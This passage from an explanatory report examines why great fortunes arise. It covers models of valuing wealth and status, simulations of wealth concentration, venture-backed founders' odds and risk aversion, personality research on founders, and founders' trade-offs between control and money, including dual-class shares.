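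In a more important concession, Carroll himself argued that the reasons people give for accumulating all lead to practically the same saving. Those he listed include love of money, pride in doing a job well, status, power and philanthropy. The mathematics doesn't depend on what v stands for. A man who treats his fortune as a score, one who wants power and one who hopes to endow a university all want a larger s. If the value of the next dollar falls at the same rate for all three, they will consume the same amount and leave the same estate.

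The desire for status can lead to the same saving as the desire for wealth itself, even though status depends on other people's fortunes. Suppose a woman values her status at ln(s/S), where s is her fortune and S is the average fortune of her rivals. This equals ln(s) − ln(S), and she can't change the second term, so it drops out of the first-order condition. If all her rivals double their fortunes, she will be less happy but will save the same amount. *Wealth in the Utility Function and Consumption Inequality* (Luo, Nie and Zou, 2021) reports something similar from a more elaborate model, whose main results still held when a person's wealth was replaced with wealth relative to the average.

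She would respond differently if she cared about the gap in dollars instead of the ratio. With a value of ln(1 + s − S), every gain by her rivals makes her next dollar worth more to her, so she saves more to catch up, as Veblen would have expected. We could therefore detect some kinds of status-seeking by watching how people respond when a rival gets richer, but not from the size of a fortune or how much its owner saves in an ordinary year.

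Carroll's evidence counts against the idea that the rich save only to consume later, and against the idea that they save mainly for their descendants' consumption. It is consistent with saving for status, control, a mission or the love of money itself. To tell these motives apart, we need cases where they would lead to different choices, such as when a founder is offered a high price for the company on condition that they leave.

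### Can a taste for wealth explain great fortunes?

If people value wealth as Carroll supposed, that should help explain why wealth is so concentrated. Economists have tested this by simulating whole populations, with contradictory results.

Francis simulated groups of 20,000 households that start work at 25 with no assets, retire at 65 and die at 80. Their incomes differ about as much as those of young American households. When the households had no taste for wealth, the richest 1% ended up with 5.5% of all wealth. When Francis added Carroll's v, their share rose to between 12.8% and 18.1%, depending on the values of a and g. The actual share in 1995 was 34.6%.

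In old age, the richest households without the taste for wealth saw their fortunes shrink from about seven times their normal yearly income at 65 to twice that income at 75, while the fortunes of those with it grew from 29 times to 55 times, although every household in the simulation knew it would die at 80. The life-cycle model had failed to produce this growth. But Francis had few guides to the right values of a and g, and adjusted g to bring the simulated inequality close to the real figure, so Robinson's objection applies to the match with real inequality.

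Luo and Young (2004), in *The Wealth Distribution and the Demand for Status*, found the opposite. People in their simulation also value wealth for the status it gives them, but the more they value status, the more equally wealth is distributed. When people gave status only a tenth of the weight they gave consumption, the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (complete equality) to 1, fell by 43%. In the extreme case, everyone had almost the same wealth.

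One reason is that everyone in Luo and Young's model wants wealth, and the poor want it most urgently. An extra dollar becomes enormously valuable as wealth approaches zero, so poor households save hard to get away from the bottom. People also dislike swings in their status, so they avoid large rises and falls in their wealth. To keep total wealth in line with the size of the economy, Luo and Young made everyone less patient as the taste for status grew, which reduced the largest fortunes. But inequality fell even when they kept patience unchanged.

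They then made status a luxury, as in Carroll's model, so that the poor had little reason to pursue it. Inequality rose again, but never above its level when nobody cared about status.

Francis attributes the contrast to her model adding the values of consumption and wealth, where earlier work multiplied them. This can't be the whole explanation, because Luo and Young's main case uses logarithms, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. A more likely cause is the relation between r and a. Luo and Young set both to 1, so wealth loses its appeal as fast as consumption does. With these preferences and a weight of one-tenth on wealth, everyone in Carroll's simple problem keeps one-eleventh of what they have, whether rich or poor. Making status a luxury lowers that share for the poor but never raises it above one-eleventh for the rich. Francis, like Carroll, sets r at 2 and a below it, so the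 share rises towards 100% as people get richer.

The simulations differ in other ways too. Luo and Young's people live forever and move up and down through the whole range of wealth, whereas Francis's start with lasting differences in income and have only 55 years. To learn how much each feature matters, we would need a simulation that changed one at a time. Until then, we can't infer from the existence of billionaires that people in general have a taste for wealth, because such a taste may spread wealth more evenly or concentrate it.

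Neither simulation includes anyone who gets rich the way Bill Gates did. Francis's households receive only wages and a safe return of 3% a year, and she thinks the largest fortunes also depend on returns like the one Gates made on a relatively modest investment in Microsoft.

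## 1961 to 2026: who chooses to found a company

Most self-made billionaires got rich by founding a company or owning a large part of one early on, not by saving wages. Few people ever try this. If those who do are already unusual, selection begins years before anyone is rich. Researchers have looked for differences in founders' motives, attitudes to risk and personalities.

### The need for achievement

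The psychologist David McClelland argued in *The Achieving Society* (1961) that entrepreneurs have a strong need for achievement, by which he meant a wish to do things well by some standard of excellence. He measured this need indirectly, by having people write short stories about ambiguous pictures and counting how often the characters tried to do something well or better than before.

In one experiment, people threw rings at a peg from any distance they liked. Those with high scores tended to stand at a middling distance, where a hit was uncertain but depended on skill. Others more often stood so close that they could hardly miss, or so far away that only luck would help. McClelland's entrepreneur therefore prefers moderate risks, where his skill matters, to gambling. Money interests him mainly as a measure of how well he is doing, so he isn't greedy. His need may never be satisfied, because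 he can follow every success with a harder task, though that task doesn't have to pay more.

In 1965 McClelland traced a small group of men who had written such stories as students fourteen years earlier. Those who went into entrepreneurial work had tended to score higher as students. This evidence is rare because the motive was measured before the career began and before any wealth. But he classed many people as entrepreneurial who had not founded anything, such as salesmen. Collins, Hanges and Locke (2004) combined 41 studies and found that achievement motivation was related both to choosing an entrepreneurial career and to doing well in it.

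### The taste for risk

Economists started instead from people's attitudes to risk. In a model that Richard Kihlstrom and Jean-Jacques Laffont published in 1979, everyone is equally able, and each person either runs a firm with uncertain profits or works for a fixed wage. If too many people choose to run firms, workers become scarce and wages rise until the most cautious owners prefer a job. In the end, everyone who runs a firm is less risk-averse than anyone who works for one.

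If owners dislike risk at all, they should earn more on average than employees to make up for the uncertainty, but many do not. Barton Hamilton (2000) found that Americans who had been in business for ten years typically earned about 35% less than they could have earned as employees. Tobias Moskowitz and Annette Vissing-Jørgensen (2002) found that owners of private companies usually had most of their money in a single firm, yet earned no more on it than a broad portfolio of public shares would have returned. The two economists suggested that owners might enjoy being their own boss, prefer long shots or overestimate their firms' chances of survival. Katya Kartashova (2014) extended their figures and found that this pattern of low returns did not hold up in later years.

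Most of these owners run shops, professional practices and building firms, and have no prospect of becoming billionaires. The founders relevant to this report are the few who raise venture capital, which is money that investment funds put into young companies in exchange for shares.

### What venture-backed founders can expect

*The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (Hall and Woodward, 2008) covers 20,961 American companies that had raised venture capital since 1987. Of these, 2,010 had listed on a stock exchange, other firms had bought 5,329, and 3,180 had definitely ended with nothing for their founders. Hall and Woodward counted another 3,904 as failures because those companies had raised no money for more than five years. The remaining 6,538 had yet to reach an outcome.

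A sale can leave the founders with nothing, because the funds usually hold shares that get their money back first. Hall and Woodward estimated that 73% of companies pay their founders nothing. In about 2.4% of companies the founders share more than $100 million, and these companies account for over half of all the money founders receive. The average was $4.4 million per founder. In the version published two years later, Hall and Woodward (2010) raised the average to $5.8 million and reported that almost three-quarters of founders got nothing.

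An average says little about whether founding is attractive, because the founder lives on a low salary for an unknown number of years and cannot borrow against the shares. Hall and Woodward handled this with a dynamic program, which solves the last year's decision first and works backwards. In year t the founder has assets A and chooses how much to consume, c, so as to reach the highest value of

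Vₜ(A) = max { u(c) + [(1 − p) · Vₜ₊₁(A′ + w) + p · E V*(A′ + X)] / 1.05 }

Here A′ = 1.05(A − c) is the assets left after consumption c, plus a year's interest, w is the startup salary, and p is the chance that the founder's time in the startup ends next year through a sale, a listing or a closure. X is the founder's payoff if it does, E is the average over possible payoffs, and V* is the value of then moving to an ordinary job. The function u is the standard utility function for consumption, with relative risk aversion r.

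Hall and Woodward then calculated how much a person would pay to become such a founder instead of taking the ordinary job. The table shows this amount, the certainty equivalent of the whole opportunity, for someone who would earn $300,000 a year in a job and $150,000 in the startup.

| r | Starts with $1 million | Starts with $5 million | Starts with $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.4 million | $4.4 million | $4.4 million |
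| 0.9 | $1.2 million | $1.6 million | $2.3 million |
| 2 | $0.2 million | $0.6 million | $1.3 million |

If the job paid $600,000, a person with $1 million and an r of 2 would have to receive $1.7 million before agreeing to found the company.

### A worked example

A simplified gamble shows why caution reduces the value so much. Suppose a founder with $0.5 million faces a 75% chance of getting nothing, a 24% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of $460 million. These numbers are invented, but the average matches the $5.8 million in Hall and Woodward's published article. The founder will end up with $0.5 million, $5.5 million or $460.5 million.

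- At r = 0 only the average matters, and 0.24 × 5 + 0.01 × 460 gives $5.8 million.
- At r = 1 the founder averages the logarithms of final wealth. The sum 0.75 ln 0.5 + 0.24 ln 5.5 + 0.01 ln 460.5 is about −0.049, which is the logarithm of $0.95 million. The gamble is therefore worth $0.45 million on top of the original half million.
- At r = 2 utility is −1/W, where W is final wealth. The average of 1/W is 0.75/0.5 + 0.24/5.5 + 0.01/460.5, or about 1.544, which corresponds to $0.65 million. The gamble is worth about $0.15 million.

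If a job would add $300,000 to the founder's savings over the same years, a person with an r of 1 should found the company and a person with an r of 2 should take the job.

The next table shows the gamble with one feature changed at a time. In the middle column, the lucky 1% win $5 million, like the other successful founders. In the last column, the founder starts with $20 million.

| r | Original gamble | No prize above $5 million | Founder starts with $20 million |
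|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.8 million | $1.25 million | $5.8 million |
| 1 | $452,000 | $411,000 | $1.78 million |
| 2 | $147,800 | $147,100 | $1.22 million |

Removing the $460 million prize lowers the gamble's value by more than three-quarters for a risk-neutral founder, by about $41,000 for a founder with an r of 1, and by less than $1,000 for a founder with an r of 2. In this model, then, the chance of an enormous fortune attracts only people who are nearly indifferent to risk. More cautious people found companies for the $5 million or for something other than money.

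The values in the last column depend partly on wealth. A founder who has already made $20 million will value the same gamble far more highly than a less wealthy founder with the same appetite for risk. Hall and Woodward drew this conclusion about founders who start again after a success, and cited an estimate that about 12% of venture-backed founders had founded a venture-backed company before. A rich founder's second or third bold venture is therefore weaker evidence of an unusual appetite for risk than the first.

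Hall and Woodward inferred that startups attract people who are less risk-averse, richer, fonder of running their own company or more optimistic about their product. Investors keep founders' salaries low partly so that only people who believe in their idea will apply, which should favour the overconfident as well as the well-informed.

### Pay that rises before the company is sold

Hall and Woodward assumed that a founder earns $150,000 a year throughout. Ewens, Nanda and Stanton (2020), in *Founder-CEO Compensation and Selection into Venture Capital-Backed Entrepreneurship*, had better information, from surveys of American technology startups in 2015 and 2017. Founders who were chief executives earned an average of $85,000 a year before the company had a product, $165,000 once it had a product but no revenue, and over $240,000 in mature startups. The surveys compared different companies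 at different stages, so the rise could reflect weak companies failing early. But founders with a product earned about 42% more than even the best-paid founders without one.

They then put rising pay into Hall and Woodward's model and kept risk aversion at the ordinary level of 2. A person who could earn $400,000 elsewhere needed $660,000 in savings, instead of $1.25 million, for founding a company to be worthwhile. People earning less than $150,000, about 95% of the population, needed no savings at all. The risk deterred only about 15% of those earning more than $225,000.

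If this is right, founding a venture-backed company does not take an exceptional tolerance for risk. But the calculation starts after investors have agreed to pay a salary. It leaves out the months or years when founders may live on savings while they look for funding, and the many founders who never get any.

Amazon also gave Ewens and colleagues a natural test when it began renting out computing power in 2006, which let internet startups build products faster and more cheaply. In the affected industries, the number of founders who had probably earned over $225,000 in their previous jobs rose by more than 70%, with little change elsewhere. The new technology can hardly have changed these people's appetite for risk or money. It made founding safer, and more people with good jobs tried it. Who founds companies therefore depends partly on how costly and risky it is to start one.

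### How the odds look now

Newer data make the gamble look worse. *Dilution vs. Risk Taking* (Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues, 2025, revised July 2026), a study of capital gains taxes, covers 157,669 companies and 248,454 founders between 1987 and 2025. It estimates that 88% of founders get nothing for their shares. In 81% of cases, none of a company's founders gets anything, and in the rest, each founder has a 39% chance of having left without a stake. The average payoff is $5.6 million after tax, but the top 1% of founders receive 79% of the money. Among founders who get anything, the median is $4.8 million.

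The 88% may be somewhat too high, because Azevedo and colleagues assume that founders who no longer appear among the shareholders received nothing. They point out that most of Facebook's five founders left before the company went public and still became rich.

They also calculated the largest pay cut a person would accept to become a founder. For someone who could take home $115,000 a year in a job, roughly the median for Americans with the right education, it was $350,000 a year at r = 0. That is more than the job pays, so someone indifferent to risk should found a company even for no pay. The largest acceptable cut fell to $28,000 at r = 0.9 and $10,000 at r = 2.

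This result and Ewens and colleagues' finding that most people have nothing to fear seem to conflict, but both could be true because the pay cuts differ in length. In Azevedo and colleagues' model, the cut lasts until the company is sold, listed or shut down, which takes 16 years on average. Ewens and colleagues' founders get a raise as soon as they have a product. A person who would refuse to earn $28,000 less for 16 years might accept a much larger cut for two years. If both results are true, the founders who most need courage would be those whose products take longest to build.

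Azevedo and colleagues repeated Hall and Woodward's calculation with the new data. Under Hall and Woodward's published estimates, the opportunity was worth $1.4 million in 2025 dollars at r = 0.9 and $0.3 million at r = 2. With the new data, it was worth minus $0.8 million and minus $1.2 million. The different period explains part of the gap, but the new figures are much lower even for companies founded up to 2008. Azevedo and colleagues think the main reason is that older databases missed many failures. Their own results also became worse for founders after the first version, of November 2025, which covered about 96,000 companies and found that 84% of founders got nothing.

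Worse odds make selection more plausible, since it takes a more unusual person to accept a worse gamble knowingly, but they also make it more plausible that founders misjudge the odds. Neither Hall and Woodward nor Ewens, Azevedo and their colleagues measured founders' risk aversion. They calculated what people with a given level of risk aversion, r, ought to do.

Suppose that, in the worked example, a founder with an r of 2 believes the chance of ending with nothing is 50% instead of 75%, and adds the other 25 percentage points to the chance of winning the $5 million prize. This founder will value the gamble at $0.42 million, almost as much as a person with an r of 1 who knows the true odds. An observer who knew only that both had decided to found a company couldn't tell which one was too optimistic and which was more willing to take risks.

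Many founders seem to be optimists. Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg asked nearly 3,000 new business owners in the 1980s about their prospects. About four-fifths rated their chances of success at 7 in 10 or better, and a third were certain they would succeed. These were mostly ordinary small businesses, and people who have just put their savings into a business have reason to talk up their chances.

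### What personality tests found

Psychologists have measured founders' personalities directly, usually on the standard Big Five traits (openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Hao Zhao and Scott Seibert (2006) combined 23 studies that compared entrepreneurs with managers. Entrepreneurs were more open and more conscientious, less agreeable and less neurotic, and about equally extraverted.

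Each difference was small. Together, the five traits had a correlation of 0.37 with being an entrepreneur rather than a manager, so they accounted for about 14% of the variation (0.37 squared). Managers are a good comparison group because they also direct people and juggle tasks, so the differences are less likely to reflect merely having authority. But most entrepreneurs in such studies own ordinary businesses, and a small average difference among them doesn't rule out a large one among the founders of giant companies.

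In 2010, Zhao, Seibert and Thomas Lumpkin looked separately at willingness to take risks and found that it was related to people's intention to start a business but not to how well the business did. Risk tolerance may therefore influence who starts a company without affecting whether it succeeds. Even its influence on who starts one is disputed. Wayne Stewart and Philip Roth (2001) combined earlier studies and found entrepreneurs, especially those who wanted their companies to grow, more willing than managers to take risks. John Miner and Nambury Raju (2004) challenged this with studies that Stewart and Roth had left out, some of which found entrepreneurs more cautious than managers.

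*The impact of founder personalities on startup success* (McCarthy, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports much larger differences. McCarthy and colleagues found 32,732 founders who were listed on Crunchbase, a directory of startups, and wrote on Twitter. They estimated each founder's personality from tweets rather than a personality test, using a commercial IBM program that infers the Big Five and 30 narrower traits from a person's choice of words. They included anyone with more than 150 words of tweets.

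They then trained another program to tell founders from employees using only these estimates. It correctly identified 77% of founders and 88% of employees. The founders stood out most for adventurousness, low modesty and high activity.

The 82.5% is less impressive than it sounds. The founders were 4,400 people whose companies had raised more than $100,000, and the 6,685 employees came from the 112 occupations with the fewest founders, such as cashiers, zoologists and detectives. Telling a funded founder from a cashier is easier than telling one from an ambitious product manager. The program would also wrongly pick out many people in the general population, where founders are rare. *The Science of Startups* (McCarthy, Gong and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that about 2.5% of people across all the occupations had ever been founders, or 25 in a group of 1,000.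 Even if the program worked as well on product managers as on cashiers, it would pick out 19 of those 25 founders and 117 of the 975 others, so only about one in seven of the people it picked would be a founder.

McCarthy and colleagues sorted the founders by personality and found six types: fighters, operators, accomplishers, leaders, engineers and developers. They admit that the names are partly a matter of taste. The result suggests that founding selects more than one kind of person. For example, operators are orderly and humble, while fighters are impulsive and uncompromising.

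They also compared the founders of successful and unsuccessful companies. The earlier version of the study used 26,781 startups, and the published version used 21,187, of which 3,442 had succeeded. Companies with three or more founders were more than twice as likely to succeed as those with one, and some combinations of founder types did better than others. The team may therefore matter more than an individual with one extreme trait.

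### Hindsight and missing failures

Tweets show how a person writes in public, and a person who has raised money and needs customers will write about new ventures with great energy and little modesty, whatever they were like before. McCarthy and colleagues assume that adult personality is stable, and therefore that the traits came first. But they also cite research in which business failure changed how founders wrote on social media. Funding and success may change it too, so part of the difference between founders and employees could be a result of founding a company.

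Failed companies are also less likely to appear in Crunchbase, because their founders may delete the profile or never create one. Suppose 100 bold and 100 cautious people each found a company. Twenty of the bold succeed and 80 fail, while ten of the cautious succeed, 60 survive modestly and 30 fail. If the failures are missing from the records, the bold appear to succeed every time and the cautious one time in seven, when the true rates are 20% and 10%. These numbers are invented, but missing failures in the older venture data also inflated estimates of what founders earn.

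The problem is worse when researchers start with successful founders. *Development and validation of a domain-specific scale of founder characteristics* describes a questionnaire based on founders' accounts and interviews with experts. Successful founders scored between 0.83 and 1.77 standard deviations higher on it than corporate managers and people who hoped to found a company. Differences in broad personality traits are usually 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. But successful founders should score high on a questionnaire based on successful founders' accounts, and they may also have learned to describe themselves that way. To find out whether the characteristics lead to success, researchers would have to give the questionnaire to people before they start companies and then see who succeeds.

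### Four traits that lead to the same decision

At least four traits could lead someone to found a company despite such odds, and only one of them is wanting wealth without limit.

| Trait | Why it leads to founding | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | The person knows the odds and accepts them | Questionnaires, with conflicting results; the economic models assume a value of r |
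| Overconfidence | The person thinks the odds are better than they are | Owners' ratings of their own chances |
| Achievement drive | The person wants a difficult task and visible results | McClelland's stories and later tests, some of them before people chose a career |
| Wanting wealth without limit | The person values the hundredth million almost as much as the first | Nothing in these studies |

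The traits McCarthy and colleagues describe do not fit neatly into any row. Adventurousness, for instance, is a liking for variety and starting new things, and a person can have it without wanting to be rich or misjudging the odds.

One argument connects founding with limitless wants. If founders accept the gamble because their r is below 1, their utility has no ceiling, so Kihlstrom and Laffont's selection for boldness would also select for limitless wants.

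But this works only if founders accept the risk because their r is low, and if r stays the same from half a million dollars to several billion. A founder may take an enormous risk for a goal that can be satisfied, like the billionaire who needs $30 billion for a single project. A founder who wants only the $5 million in the worked example, enough never to need a job again, has no reason to continue after winning it.

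Such founders would look like successes in most of this research. McCarthy and colleagues count a startup as successful if it lists on a stock exchange, buys another company or is itself bought, so their measure groups founders who sold and left with founders who would never sell. Startups are sold much more often than they go public. In Azevedo and colleagues' data, buyers acquired 22,640 companies, at an average value of $131 million, while 2,669 went public, at an average of $1.3 billion. Few founders become billionaires from a sale of ordinary size, so founders who become billionaires have usually kept a large stake for much longer, whether because they turned buyers down, cared more about control than money, or never had an offer worth taking.

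## 2003 to 2026: founders who choose control over money

A founder who refuses to sell shares may care more about the votes they carry than about the money. Wasserman argued in *The founder's dilemma* (2008) that people start companies both to get rich and to be in charge, and that these goals mostly conflict. A young company lacks capital, managers and contacts, and the people who can supply them want shares and a say in decisions. Founders who give up more equity usually have a more valuable company in the end, but often someone else is running it. Wasserman described this as a choice between being "rich" and being "king".

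Lew Cirne founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997 and soon gave investors three of the five seats on its board. The board then replaced him as chief executive with Richard Williams, who sold the company for $375 million in 2006. According to *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (Wasserman, 2017), Cirne admitted that he could never have built so much value himself, but painfully regretted the decisions that had lost him the job. At his next company, New Relic, he put in his own money for as long as he could, kept control of the board and stayed chief executive, even though this slowed the company's growth. Someone who saw only that he kept more of his second company might have concluded that success had made him greedier.

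### The price of staying in charge

In a 2017 study, Wasserman tested the trade-off on 6,130 private American startups in technology and the life sciences, using yearly surveys from 2005 to 2012. The median company was about six years old and had 26 employees. He gave each company a control score from 0 to 2, with one point if a founder was still chief executive and one if founders and other insiders held most of the board seats. A founder was still chief executive in 49% of the companies, but insiders held a majority of the board in only 21%.

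He measured a company's value by the price investors paid per share in the latest funding round, multiplied by the number of shares that existed before it. About half of the companies answered more than once, so he could compare each of them with itself in other years. In simplified form, his equation was

ln V = F + bK + other factors

where V is the company's value, K is its control score and F is a constant for that company, known as a fixed effect. The constant absorbs everything about a company that doesn't change, such as the quality of its original idea. The other factors include its age, its hires and the kind of investors it has.

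Wasserman's estimates of b, −0.158 and −0.199, mean that each additional level of founder control lowers a company's value by 14.6% when he compares each company with itself, and by 18.0% when he compares all the companies with each other. He reports these reductions as 17.1% and 22.0%, but those are the percentages a company gains when its founder gives up a level. The table applies the 14.6% reduction to a company that would be worth $100 million if its founder controlled neither the board nor the top job.

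| What the founder controls | Company's value | Value of a 20% stake |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $100 million | $20 million |
| The top job or the board | $85.4 million | $17.1 million |
| Both | $72.9 million | $14.6 million |

A founder with 20% of the shares therefore gives up $5.4 million by staying fully in charge. But founders who bring in fewer investors also tend to keep more shares. If this founder had kept 30%, the stake would be worth $21.9 million, slightly more than a 20% stake would be worth if the founder had given up control. Wasserman measured how a founder's control affects the company's value and left its effect on the founder's own wealth to later research.

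The cost appeared only in companies at least three years old. This fits a "paradox" Wasserman described in 2003, in which a founder's success can make replacing them more useful. A founder who succeeds in developing a product then has to sell it and manage a larger organization, which takes different skills.

Low value could also cause founder control. Investors avoid weak companies, so nobody asks their founders for board seats or brings in a new chief executive. Comparing each company with itself over time adjusts for lasting weaknesses, but not for changes in how well the company is doing. If a startup signs a large customer, venture capitalists may invest, take board seats and pay a higher price per share, all in the same year. In the equation, the rise in value would then look like an effect of the founders losing control, even though the customer caused it. Wasserman also got similar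 results when he compared companies whose founders, teams and industries were alike, but this adjusts only for what the survey measured.

A different bias makes founder control look better than it is, because boards often replace founders when a company is in trouble. Ewens and Marx (2017), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, found that venture-backed companies that replaced a founder did worse than others. To isolate the effect of replacement, they used changes to 14 US states' laws on non-compete agreements, which stop executives from moving to a rival. These changes affect how easily a startup can hire an outside manager, whether or not it is doing well. When they counted only the differences in replacement that came from the laws, they found that replacing founders improved performance. Calibre One's *Want a Better Exit?* quotes their estimate that a 14% increase in the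 probability of replacement predicts a 25% higher probability of a successful sale or stock-market listing.

This supports Wasserman's reading, at least for companies that would replace a founder if they could find someone good. It is weaker evidence about founders whom no board would think of replacing. Replacement can also be risky. Chen (2021) studied 4,172 Danish startups in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs* and found that those that replaced the founder were much more likely to fail, while the survivors among them grew considerably faster.

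### Votes without ownership

Some founders avoid much of the trade-off by issuing two classes of shares with different numbers of votes. Suppose a company has 100 million shares. The founder holds 20 million, each with ten votes, and the public holds 80 million with one vote each. The founder has 200 million of the 280 million votes, or 71%, but owns only 20% of the company. If she sells half of her shares and they convert to one vote each, as company rules usually require, she still has 53% of the votes.

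A founder whose shares carry k votes each needs just over 1/(k + 1) of all shares to hold a majority of the votes. The table gives the smallest stake that secures control of a company worth $100 billion.

| Votes per founder share | Share of the company needed | Value of that stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $50 billion |
| 10 | 9.1% | $9.1 billion |
| 30 | 3.2% | $3.2 billion |

Ten votes is the usual number, but Renaissance Capital, which researches stock-market listings, cites the travel-software company Navan as a recent example with 30.

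Dual-class shares were once rare. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) counts them in 6.6% of American listings in 2000 and 41.1% in 2025, and in almost half of technology listings that year. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) uses a somewhat different sample and reports a rise from about 10% to 35%. SpaceX listed with dual-class shares in June 2026. Founders were chief executives of 47% of the dual-class companies at listing, compared with 38% of the others.

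Founders may always have wanted voting control and only recently been able to insist on it, so the increase doesn't prove that they have become keener on control. Adams and Ferreira review work by Aggarwal and colleagues, who found that founders kept more control when private investors had plenty of money to offer. Founders of internet companies also kept more control after cloud computing made startups cheaper to build.

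It is unclear whether this hurts outside shareholders. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, in a study that Adams and Ferreira review, matched 563 dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. At listing, the dual-class companies were worth about 14% more relative to their assets, but from the seventh year they were worth less. Only companies run by founders younger than the median age of 49 had the early advantage.

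Studies of share returns seem to contradict each other. Ritter found that over three years, dual-class technology companies beat the market by 13.8 percentage points on average, while single-class ones trailed it by 15.4. MSCI's *The Performance Record of Control Skew in US IPOs* (2026), which covers very large listings from 2011 to 2021, reports that the median company with unequal votes trailed the market by 22.4 points a year, compared with 16 for the rest. The samples differ, and Ritter's figures are averages while MSCI's are medians. If nine companies lose half their value and one grows tenfold, the average investment gains 45% and the median one loses 50%. Founder control may produce many disappointments and a few enormous successes, the same pattern that produces billionaires.

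### Why a wish for control looks like greed

In a company with one vote per share, a founder who wants a secure majority has to own more than half of it. If the company's value rises from $100 billion to $200 billion, her fortune grows by more than $50 billion, although she has no more power than before and may not want the money. If she owns 51% and the company raises capital by increasing its number of shares by a quarter, her stake falls to 41%. To keep her majority she has to acquire more shares, even though she still only wants to control one company.

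Adams and Ferreira quote Elon Musk explaining in 2025 why he wanted a larger say at Tesla, which has only one class of shares: "I just don't feel comfortable building a robot army here and then being ousted". If he meant it, he wanted the shares for their votes, but someone who wanted the money could have said the same thing.

Dual-class shares make it easier to tell the two motives apart. A founder with ten votes per share needs just over 9% of the company for a majority. If she owns 30%, she could sell more than two-thirds of her stake without losing control. Selling most of the surplus would suggest that she had been holding the shares for power. If she keeps it all, control can't be her only reason, but she isn't necessarily greedy. She may want to avoid tax on the gain, expect the price to rise or want a buffer against dilution from future share issues.

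Adams and Ferreira also ask why founders with strong bargaining power use it to get votes instead of a higher price. Founders may enjoy power, or use it to benefit themselves at other shareholders' expense. They may also have a project that will look like a failure for years before it succeeds, and need the votes to stop shareholders from ending it. Supporters of dual-class shares make this argument, according to Reuters' *Explainer-From Meta to SpaceX* (2026). Control, like wealth, would then be a way for a founder with a mission to achieve it.

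### What investors look for

Founders of giant companies have usually had to persuade venture capitalists first, most of whom depend on rare successes. Ewens and Marx note that only 0.39% of some 22,000 venture-backed startups founded between 1987 and 2008 ended up worth $500 million or more. This gives investors a reason to prefer founders who will not sell early.

Suppose a founder owns 40% of a startup and a venture fund owns 20%. A buyer offers $50 million. If the owners refuse, the company has a 10% chance of becoming worth $1 billion and a 90% chance of becoming worthless. The fund would get $10 million from the sale and an average of $20 million from refusing. It holds many such stakes, so it can risk losing this one for a higher average return and would rather refuse.

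The founder would get $20 million from the sale. If she has another $0.5 million and logarithmic utility (r = 1), refusing is worth as much to her as having $0.98 million in total, so she should sell. If she cares only about money and knows the odds, she should refuse only if her r is below about 0.25, meaning she is almost indifferent to risk. She might also refuse because she overestimates the odds, but with logarithmic utility she would have to put the chance of success above 56%. If she already had $100 million from an earlier company, a chance of just over 11% would be enough, so she might refuse an offer she would have accepted before she was rich.

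Investors' accounts of their choices give only weak support for this kind of selection. Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2020), in *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, surveyed 885 venture capitalists and found that they considered the management team somewhat more important than the business. An earlier version, *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions*, reports that the team was the most important factor for 47% of firms, and business factors such as the product or market for 37%. Investors most often wanted a team to have ability, followed by industry experience, passion, entrepreneurial experience and teamwork. Californian investors rated passion almost as highly as ability. Ambition isn't among the reported qualities, and a founder can be passionate about a product while wanting only a moderate amount of money.

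George Robson, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia Capital, gave student founders a similar answer. According to NYU's *Ambition, Execution, and Attention*, investors often bet on the quality of a founder and the founder's thinking more than on early results. Investors may also select for traits they don't name, and a survey can't detect that. Better evidence would come from measuring founders' aims before investors decide, then comparing the founders they fund with those they turn down.

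Wasserman cites a small piece of direct evidence from interviews by Raphael Amit and colleagues, in which two founders volunteered that they had struggled to raise money because venture capitalists thought they cared too little about financial gain. Wasserman advises investors to find out whether a founder cares more about value or control, and to choose those who care about value. If investors follow this advice, they select against founders who want control above all. Those founders may then reach the top only by hiding that preference, or by doing so well that investors accept their terms.

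### Founders who sell

Most successful founders get a chance to leave with money. The investors in the survey said about three-quarters of their successful investments ended in a sale to another company, and the rest in a stock-market listing. Founders who sell rarely run a giant company afterwards, at least not the one they sold.

Repeated offers can make this a powerful filter. If 90 founders each have a 50% chance of accepting any offer, and ten more determined founders each have a 10% chance, about six of the 90 and seven of the ten will still be in charge after four offers. The determined founders' share of those in charge will have risen from a tenth to over half, even though no founder became more determined.

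But "determined" here only means unlikely to sell. A founder may refuse an offer because she loves the work, wants control, has a mission, expects a better price or wants the largest possible fortune. Her investors may also have blocked the sale. To tell which, we would need to know what the offers were and why she turned them down, which rarely becomes public unless a founder wants to tell the story.

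Selling a company also doesn't prove that a founder has had enough. Practical Founders' *Most SaaS Founders Do It Again After a Successful Exit* gives one adviser's estimate that, of the hundreds of software founders he knew who had sold their companies, more than 80% later started something else. *Rich or Dead*, which the founders' club Hampton published to promote its research, puts the share who start building again immediately at 92%. Both figures are probably too high, because an adviser to founders and a founders' club are likely to lose touch with people who retire. The 80% figure might also include founders who only started a small consultancy.

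Wasserman's survey has firmer data on repeat founders. In 47% of the companies, the main founder had started a company before. That figure includes founders whose earlier company failed and excludes those who sold a company and never started another. None of these sources shows what share of founders retire, start another company or turn to philanthropy after selling.

If the true share who start again is anywhere near 80%, early sales remove fewer restless people than they seem to. Many founders who sell might be satisfied with their money but not with their achievements, like Schumpeter's entrepreneur, who enjoys creating and leaves a finished business for something difficult. These founders would not appear on a list of long-serving heads of giant companies, even though their aims are not modest.

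### Founders whom boards remove

Other founders want to stay in charge but can't. Ewens and Malenko, in *Board Dynamics over Startup Lifecycle*, found that entrepreneurs typically control the board when a venture-backed company starts. After the second round of funding, independent directors usually hold the deciding vote, and later the venture capitalists take control. Owning most of the shares doesn't fully protect founders, because investors can negotiate for board seats separately. In Wasserman's sample, founders owned more than half of the equity in 41% of companies, but insiders held most of the board seats in only about half as many.

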